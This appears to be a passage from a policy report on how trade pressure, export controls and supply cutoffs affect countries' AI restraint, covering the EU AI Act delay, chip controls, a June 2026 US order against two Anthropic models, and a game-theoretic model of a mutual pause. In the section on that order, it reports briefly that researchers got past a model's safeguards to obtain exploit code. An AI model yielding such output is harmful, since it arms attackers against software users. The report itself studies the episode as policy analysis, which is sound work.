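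On 25 November the USTR (2026) ruled that 14 economies had harmed American commerce by producing more manufactured goods than their markets justified. It proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026) reports that the rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 deal and that the European Commission rejected the finding.

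This case concerns factories, so the EU could not end it by repealing the DMA or the AI Act. It raises *q* in the formula, the chance of a tariff even after a digital concession. The steel threat still gives the EU something to gain by conceding. On 1 December, steel tariffs stood at 50 percent and the trade deal remained under strain, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).

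### What became of the AI Act's deadlines

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The Commission had first proposed tying their start to the availability of technical standards, according to its explanatory text. Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead, so another postponement would need another law.

The law firm Steptoe notes that much of the Act kept its original dates. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists ten banned practices, up from eight. The Omnibus also set out new inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

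Some of the changes will outlast the delay, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, confirms that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change. Sixteen more months of sales will therefore leave more systems permanently outside the rules. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk, and replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

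Observers disagree about how much these changes matter. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch (2026) found that, apart from the delay, they gave less relief than expected. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which considers the Act too burdensome, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only bought time. The rules for frontier models have survived on paper, but those for high-risk uses have lost some scope and will protect nobody until the end of 2027.

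### Washington or European industry?

The United States has pressed the EU over its AI Act. In Paris in February 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). The US Mission to the EU then lobbied against the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act (Verdict, 2025). In November 2025, Anadolu Agency reported that the EU was considering delaying the Act, partly because of pressure from the Trump administration (*EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure*, 2025).

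Breton agreed, writing that "no one is fooled over the transatlantic origin of these attempts", as quoted in ITPro's *Big tech looks set to swerve AI regulations*. The Commission acknowledged "constant contacts" with Washington but denied that a foreign country could decide EU law, according to TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules*.

European companies had been complaining for longer. The law firm DLA Piper dates industry pressure on the Commission to 2021, when Joe Biden was president and the Commission first proposed the Act. In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules.

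The EU had settled its trade deal with Trump in the meantime, which makes the change look suspicious. But Mario Draghi, whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, had also called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and France and Germany backed a one-year delay. The official reason was also true. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply, and many governments had not appointed the authorities that would check compliance. Bologa and Rostoum, of a Washington think tank, argued that a delay could improve enforcement by giving the authorities time to hire and prepare, but would look like a concession to industry unless it required visible progress.

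The content of the Omnibus fits European demands better than American ones. The code of practice and the duties on general-purpose models mainly affect American developers, and the EU left those duties in place. The exemption for machinery helps an industry in which Europe, particularly Germany, is strong. The EU also did not amend the DMA, the law that attracted the most serious threats.

This evidence doesn't clearly separate foreign pressure from industry pressure, because American companies lobby heavily in Brussels. Verdict cites campaigners' estimate that big technology companies spent more than 151 million euros on lobbying there in 2025, and Fortune reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also criticised the Act's definition of high-risk AI. A government can also yield through weak enforcement. It is too early to tell how strict the Commission will be, because it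 has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

Most likely, late standards and European lobbying would have caused a delay even without Trump, and American pressure made it easier to agree on one. Foreign competition influenced the decision more than tariffs did, because European companies argued that the rules would hold them back against less restricted rivals.

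### Canada and South Korea

Canada gave in to US pressure over its digital services tax within days. The tax took 3 percent of large companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the first payments, going back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June. Two days later Prime Minister Mark Carney's government said it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

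About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, while Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise around 7 billion Canadian dollars over five years. The government could find that money elsewhere, but the protection a safety rule provides would be harder to replace. Canada gained little from the concession. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 percent in August and broke off talks again in October over an advertisement by the province of Ontario.

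South Korea relies on the United States for defence and as an export market. In a joint fact sheet with the White House in November 2025, it promised that its laws on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. Its AI Basic Act, which places duties on providers of high-impact AI, still took effect as planned in January 2026, although the government gave companies at least a year before it would fine them. Washington focused on rules that cost American platforms money, and South Korea could keep its AI law, despite its dependence, while making concessions on those rules.

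### Hormones and genetically modified crops

The EU has kept one safety rule through decades of trade pressure. Since 1989 it has banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which are common on American farms. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose appeals body found in 1998 that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and in July 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of trade a year. The United States then imposed 100 percent duties on European foods, including Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard.

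The tariffs hurt the targeted producers but affected less than a tenth of a percent of the EU's goods exports to the United States. They also provoked resentment. French farmers led by José Bové, who produced milk for Roquefort, dismantled a half-built McDonald's and became heroes to many people. In a 2009 settlement, the EU agreed to admit a quota of hormone-free beef without duty. The United States lifted its tariffs in 2011, and the EU's ban remains.

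The dispute over genetically modified crops ended less clearly. The EU stopped approving new ones in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, and the EU resumed approvals the next year. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that several member states had banned approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

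The EU gave up its pause on approving modified crops and now lets in many of them, mostly as animal feed. But it still keeps most of them out of its fields, and a 2015 law allows member states to ban growing them for reasons other than safety, which more than half have done. A country under pressure over AI might similarly drop a general ban and keep limits on the uses its voters most dislike, although this would not help if the danger came from the imported product itself.

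In both disputes, the rules tied retaliation to the trade the complaining country had lost. The United States now imposes tariffs without waiting for the WTO, whose appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. EU goods exports to the United States were worth about 530 billion euros in 2024. Raising tariffs on all of them by ten percentage points would add about 53 billion euros a year in duties if trade did not fall, several hundred times the hormone duties. The hormone case is good evidence that a popular rule can survive a small, predictable penalty, but weaker evidence that such a rule would survive a threat to a whole economy's exports.

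### The Brussels effect and its limits

The EU's size makes it a target, but also lets it influence companies elsewhere. In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and it may then apply them worldwide. Bradford argued that this happens when a large market has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, when the regulated activity cannot easily move away, and when running the European business separately would cost the company more than following the same rules everywhere. Foreign companies that already comply may then ask their own governments for similar laws, so that their domestic competitors bear the same costs.

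AI meets the last condition only in part. Developers are unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe because training is so expensive. A European duty to test a model or document its training may therefore affect the version that everyone uses. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. Once a model exists, however, a company can easily switch off a feature for European users or release it there later, as Apple and Meta have done. Europe's ban on social scoring also does not prevent a company from selling a scoring system elsewhere.

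The Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, means that a European restraint regime may also make models safer for people outside Europe. But it gives other governments more reason to object, because the United States has a much weaker complaint against a rule that changes products only in Europe than against one that changes what American companies sell at home.

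A government can also discourage its own companies from applying foreign rules worldwide. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, warned American technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy European or British rules. A similar warning about AI safety tests would be harder to justify, since the tests need not make a product worse for Americans.

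European sales conditions have the least influence over work that a company does not sell. A laboratory can develop and use a powerful model internally without offering it in Europe, so the EU cannot set the pace of frontier research by controlling access to its market. Its influence would also shrink if developers of the best models had more customers than they could serve. A developer could then leave the European market at little loss to itself, and European companies would no longer have access to its model.

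## Cutting off chips and models

An AI developer might leave the European market by choice, but its own government could also order it to stop selling there, which would be supply denial. Supply denial takes away an input, whereas a tariff takes away some of a country's customers, and its exporters can look for others. A hospital that loses the model it uses to read scans has to find a replacement or go back to reading them without a model. The damage depends on how much worse the best replacement is and how long the switch takes.

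Few states can cut off another country's supplies effectively. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, argues that a state needs a near monopoly, because otherwise the buyer goes elsewhere. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and missiles. The United States has no comparable share of world demand for imports, so its tariffs give it less leverage.

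### The narrow points in the AI supply chain

American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC's factories depend on equipment from a few suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Data centre operators rent out the chips' computing power, and developers sell access to their models over the internet.

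American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that three American companies accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025: Nvidia with 67 percent, Google with 18 and Amazon with 11. The United States, Europe and Japan together create 89 percent of the value in chipmaking equipment.

| What a supplier withholds | Who could withhold it | When the buyer feels it | Main substitute |
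|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Over years, since installed machines keep working | Older machines |
| AI chips | United States, Taiwan | Over months, since installed chips keep working | Smuggled, rented or domestic chips |
| Rented computing power | Mainly the United States | At once | Other cloud companies |
| Access to closed models | Mainly the United States | At once | Other developers' models, including open-weight ones |
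| Refined rare earths | China | Within weeks or months | Very little at first |

A country that had banned frontier training would need fewer new chips, so a chip embargo would harm it less. But the country would rely more on foreign models, and a supplier can cut off access to those within hours.

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how states exploit such narrow points. Global networks tend to develop hubs, through which most of the money, information or goods pass. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what others do through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owner. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that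 banks use for international payments. With the internet, the United States could obtain information from American companies but had no institutions for making them cut other countries off.

AI companies are hubs of both kinds. Anthropic can see enough of its customers' activity to trace fraudulent accounts to particular Chinese companies, and it can block anyone it chooses. Until June 2026 it was unclear whether the US government could order Anthropic to block foreigners in general.

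### From CoCom to the chip rules

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members kept common lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto an exception. One willing seller could still seriously undermine these controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied equipment that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. The American Action Forum concludes that CoCom delayed the Soviet bloc in acquiring technology but did not stop it. *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, by Chung, a former US intelligence officer, treats that delay as a success and recommends a similar committee for AI.

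The controls on China have targeted a whole industry, not just particular weapons. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces them to 2019.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Under American pressure, the Netherlands stops ASML from sending its most advanced machines to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
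| October 2023 | The limits expand to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more equipment come under control |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule caps chip exports to most countries; the Trump administration later declines to enforce it |
| January 2026 | The United States starts to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case |
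| November 2026 | New limits cover chips and rented computing power in third countries |

The January 2026 change loosened the rules for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200. Exporters had faced a presumption of refusal, but can now obtain a licence if they meet conditions that include independent testing, checks on customers and proof that enough chips remain for American buyers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

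The November rule tightened the chip controls again. It names Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as likely routes for chips to reach China, and requires a licence to ship advanced chips to those countries, except to data centres run by American companies. Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, although systems for online shopping and social media are exempt. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The November rule took effect on the 19th (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)), so its results will not be visible for months.

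### Slowing a rival to afford restraint

Export controls could help a leading country restrain itself. If they slow Chinese developers, American ones can hold back for longer without losing their lead. In Gan's example of a six-month lead, halving the speed of the follower's own research would mean it took about 16 months to catch up instead of 12. But in Gan's full model, the controls would have to cut the follower's computing power by three-quarters to halve its research speed. The gain could be larger if a shortage of chips also made it harder to copy the leader's models.

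Most supporters of the controls do not want to use the extra months to slow down. CNAS and Chung both want the United States to extend its lead and sell more AI abroad. Controls reduce the risk of falling behind during a slowdown, but a government would still have to decide on one.

A pause could also weaken the controls. If American laboratories stopped training frontier models, they would buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would have more reason to lobby for sales to China. The requirement to show that American buyers have enough chips would also become easier to meet, just when the United States most needed to slow China down. A government planning a pause would first have to block such sales.

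### How much the controls have delayed China

China does have far fewer advanced chips. Chung puts the American total at roughly ten times China's. According to CNAS, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the computing power and no new chips would take about 27 months to match a model that a rival trains today:

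8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27.

Yet measured gaps between American and Chinese models have mostly been four to eight months. The national totals may exaggerate the difference between individual developers, and Chinese companies make up for part of the shortage by copying American models. They also get more chips than the controls are supposed to allow.

Some buyers in China get smuggled chips. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The American Action Forum blames the smuggling on the US government's inability to track chips at scale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would address this. In the biggest known breach, TSMC manufactured what Chung describes as millions of advanced chips that ended up with Huawei, the main Chinese designer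 of AI chips, despite American restrictions on supplying it.

Other Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A developer that could not import Nvidia chips could still legally use them in a foreign data centre (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in 2025 and did not replace it until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use. Some companies may also have bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reports that this possibility prompted the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), to issue guidance reminding exporters that they also need a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company abroad.

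China is also trying to replace American chips with its own. It has put nearly $100 billion into a national semiconductor fund, according to CNAS. Chung cites industry experts who think that older ASML machines, which China may still buy for less advanced work, can produce Huawei's AI chips. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say tighter controls could speed up the shift to domestic chips. That may be true, but China seems to want its own chips whether or not the United States sells it better ones. It set up the semiconductor fund in 2014, well before the chip controls, and in September 2025 its regulators reportedly told large companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for them and could legally sell.

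The effect of the controls is uncertain because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. They have probably slowed China somewhat, and may have done more to limit how widely it can use AI, since serving millions of customers or running thousands of automated researchers takes a lot of chips. Leaks weaken the controls but do not show that tighter ones would fail. A leading country could reasonably hope to gain a few extra months from controls, but planning on years would be risky.

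### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The United States first cut off foreign access to AI models, as opposed to chips, in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small number of trusted organisations. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to everyone. Researchers at Amazon then got around those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. US officials learned of the researchers' report.

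On 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

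The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one this broadly. The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

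Britain and the EU asked for exemptions. The administration reportedly intended to refuse Britain and discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the EU without committing to it, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners, which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

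Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. It works more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

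The government cited national security, saying hostile users might get past the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, the order denied attackers very little capability.

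Some observers suspected a different motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the government may have wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was available.

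None of these explanations involves another country's AI rules. The order treated countries with strict rules the same as countries with none, so it is not an example of a supply cutoff breaking a country's restraint. But it shows that the United States can use a private letter to make a developer cut off the rest of the world within hours. The government improvised the kind of institution that Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet, though the legal doubts make it less secure than a statute would be.

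The order was arguably also an act of American restraint, since it kept a model off the market for safety reasons. A US law that blocked the release of dangerous models could affect foreign users in the same way. They might see restraint by a leading country as an attempt to keep the best AI for itself.

### Whether a supplier could break another country's rules

The United States could threaten to withhold frontier models unless the EU dropped its duties on their developers. The EU gets more than 80 percent of its technology from outside the bloc (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). But the June episode suggests that a short cut-off would do limited harm. AI Frontiers argued at the time that most European businesses did not need the best Anthropic models, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and open-weight models were only months behind.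 The main exception was defending computer networks.

A threat covering all American developers would be much more serious. Carrying it out would also cost those developers their European revenue and send customers to China. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, which American export controls cannot prevent. China could refuse to release later versions, but it could not take back open models that Europeans had already downloaded.

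Europe's experience with Russian energy gives some idea of how long a large market needs to replace a supplier. According to the IMF (2026), Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from 45 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2025, and its share of oil imports from 27 to 3 percent. Europe kept its policy towards Russia, although the European Commission estimates that higher energy bills cut incomes by about 1,000 euros per person in 2021–22. Replacing American AI could be harder, because Norwegian gas is as good as Russian gas, while the gap between the best AI models and the rest might widen as buyers look for a substitute. A dependent country would also have less money than the EU to pay for the change, and fewer suppliers competing for its business.

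A buyer may also doubt that weakening its rules would secure its access, because the June order hit countries that had done nothing to provoke it.

The fear of being cut off may weaken restraint more than an actual threat does. After the June order, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building competitive AI. Several French politicians called for France to develop its own models. Just before the shutdown, according to Nolan, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. A country can build its own AI under strict safety rules, and domestic capacity may help it defend those rules. But developers will tell a government in a hurry to catch up that the rules are slowing them down. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, suggested that Europe work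 with other countries and develop smaller, more efficient models instead of joining an all-out race.

### China's rare-earth controls

A country can resist being cut off if it controls something the supplier needs. In April 2025, soon after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export certain rare earths. According to the IMF, the resulting shortage threatened to close car, defence and electronics production lines in the United States and elsewhere. By June the two governments had announced a framework deal. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs), Farrell and Newman describe that deal as the moment when other countries began using methods against the United States that it had long used against them.

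At the end of September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms, which would have closed a common way around the chip controls. In October China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, both governments suspended these measures for a year. CFR's *Weaponizing Interdependence* credits the rare-earth controls and China's refusal to buy American farm goods with persuading Washington to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. The EU, by contrast, accepted high American tariffs that summer.

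The truce still held in early December 2026, but only through short extensions. China extended its pause on the October controls until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause on export limits affecting other critical minerals runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

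China's leverage has limits. The United States suspended its blacklist extension but kept its main chip controls, and it issued the November rule on foreign data centres only a week after China extended the truce. Rare-earth buyers can also find other suppliers over time. After China cut off shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 to about 60 percent over the next decade.

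If China limited its own AI, its control over rare earth supplies would help it resist foreign pressure to change course. Few other countries have anything comparable. The Netherlands has ASML, but the company's machines contain American parts, and the United States claims authority over many foreign products that depend on American technology.

The rare-earth dispute makes chip controls a less reliable support for an American pause. Chung warns that Washington has begun to treat the controls as something to trade. If American laboratories had stopped training because they expected China to stay short of chips, China could threaten to withhold rare earths unless the United States allowed chip sales. The American government would then have to choose between protecting car and weapons production and keeping the lead that let it risk a pause.

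## From one country's restraint to a mutual one

Chip controls might give a leading country a few extra months in which it can hold back without losing its lead. It would have far more time if its rival held back too, so a country may restrain itself first in the hope that the rival will follow.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood described a method for turning one country's restraint into mutual restraint. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state announces a small concession, explains its purpose, sets a date and invites the other side to respond however it chooses. It then carries out the concession on time, even if the other side has not responded, and lets outsiders verify this. If the rival responds, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state does just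 enough to undo the gain and tries again later. The state keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, so a failed attempt does it little harm.

Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists found in laboratory games that players who announced concessions and then made them got more cooperation from their opponents. But those players had little at stake. Whether this approach works also depends on what the rival wants. In a trust dilemma, the rival mainly needs reassurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believes the concession knows it can race unopposed, so it will reciprocate only if it expects to lose something later by exploiting the offer.

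### What makes a concession convincing

A rival learns little from a concession that a deceitful country would also make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a reassuring step must involve a sacrifice large enough to deter a state that plans to exploit the other side, but small enough that an honest state will still make it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5 to an honest country, while a deceitful one would gain 3 by racing once its rival relaxed. Only the honest country would sacrifice 4 to win its rival's trust. If the deceitful country would gain 10, no concession can distinguish the two, because it would make any sacrifice that the honest one would.

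Advanced AI may be closer to the second case. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a promise about how a country will use AI, and they leave aside the option of not building superintelligence at all.

They see two main obstacles. One is that AI might change how well penalties deter a country from breaking a promise. A penalty that looks large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The other is that a government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

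A state can commit itself with a public pledge, which carries a penalty only if the state breaks it. But American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and gained from it, and other countries might be unable to punish a dominant power. Patell and Guest also consider costs that a state bears up front, bears in instalments or can partly recover later. The strongest assurances would make the threatening action very difficult or impossible, but some depend on technology that does not yet exist.

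They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which an adversary is unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States will achieve it first, and whether it would abuse its position. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

A pause on building AI avoids much of the first obstacle, because the country never acquires the power it promises not to abuse. But it does nothing about the second, because foreign governments know that a new president could restart training on the same chips.

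### First moves in 1963, 1991 and 2022

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had halted production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. France and China refused to join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, continued until 1980.

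The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied these exchanges in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) and noted that the two sides gave up little in the early steps. The United States had just finished a large series of tests, and the Soviet bombers were probably due to be phased out anyway. Kennedy's speech also announced that the three governments had agreed to hold talks on a test ban, so they might have reached a treaty without his suspension. Still, the suspension was well chosen, because weapons laboratories could keep working while underground tests continued, and other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere without inspections. Kennedy had argued a year earlier that the laboratories could not stay on standby.

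The fastest exchange came in 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, President George H. W. Bush worried about who would control thousands of short-range Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. A treaty would have taken years, so on 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. He also declared a one-year pause in nuclear testing. This time the United States followed, when Congress imposed a pause in 1992, and it has not carried out a nuclear explosion since.

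By the middle of 1992 Russia had brought the Soviet Union's tactical weapons back from the other republics. Britain and France also made cuts, but China did not. The exchange removed many weapons quickly, but the promises included no inspections, so nobody outside Russia could confirm how many weapons it destroyed. American officials later said that Russia had not done everything it promised, and it is thought to keep more than a thousand short-range warheads.

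In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier, a Russian test had scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. By the end of 2023 more than thirty countries had joined the pledge, including Canada, Japan, Germany and Britain. The UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 in favour of such pledges in December 2022. But Russia, China and India, the only other countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, have not made the pledge. India abstained from the UN vote, and Russia and China voted against the resolution and objected that the United States could still develop and keep such weapons.

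Each of the three first moves required little sacrifice. By 1991 short-range nuclear weapons had lost most of their targets in Eastern Europe, and the United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008. The replies that mattered came from governments that had their own reasons to stop. Countries that were still building up their forces did not reciprocate. Gorbachev's 1985 pause in nuclear testing followed much of Osgood's method but failed because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing.

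A pledge of AI restraint from China would matter much more than thirty from countries without frontier developers. The United States would need to open with a step that does it little harm if China refuses to reciprocate and that the Chinese government can easily check. It could invite foreign experts to observe safety tests, for example, or suspend a narrow kind of research for a few months. A full halt to frontier training meets neither condition.

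### Gan's agreement game

If the first moves succeed and two countries agree to a formal pause, the main benefit is that it can last longer than a unilateral one. In Gan's simulations, a mutual pause of twelve months is barely safer than a unilateral one. The chance of catastrophe is 27 percent, compared with 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 80 percent in a race. But a leader that pauses alone for more than twelve months loses its lead, whereas a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent and one of 36 months to about 2 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If it does not, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

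Gan then asks whether both countries would accept such a pause and keep to it. In the model, surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, each can expect half of that control. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race.

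| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advances while its rival stays paused | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses, as does its rival | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races, as does its rival | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Stays paused while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, but could gain another 0.7 by cheating.

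Monitoring can remove the temptation. If a country discovers in time that its rival is cheating, it can restart its own programme, which leaves both with the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat is believable because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 it would get by staying paused. If *p* is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating pays on average

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*).

This falls to 2.5, the payoff from complying, when *p* is about 32 percent. Catching one cheat in three is therefore enough to deter a government that decides by its average payoff. That detection rate is much less reassuring to the other side, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

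The countries must reach that 32 percent before it is too late to respond. If cheating leads to *m* discoveries a month on average, and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

With twelve months to respond, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months. Halving that time doubles the monitoring the countries need.

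Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, and Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring, *m*, reduces that gain by 27. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, the response time must be at least 6.9 months. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring both countries would accept would catch only about half of all cheating in time.

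### Why the time to respond gets shorter

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but both keep buying chips to serve their customers. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts a secret project later has more chips to put into it and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. The catch-up time calculated earlier, twelve months at the start of the pause, keeps falling.

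| Month of the pause when cheating begins | Months the leader has to respond | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

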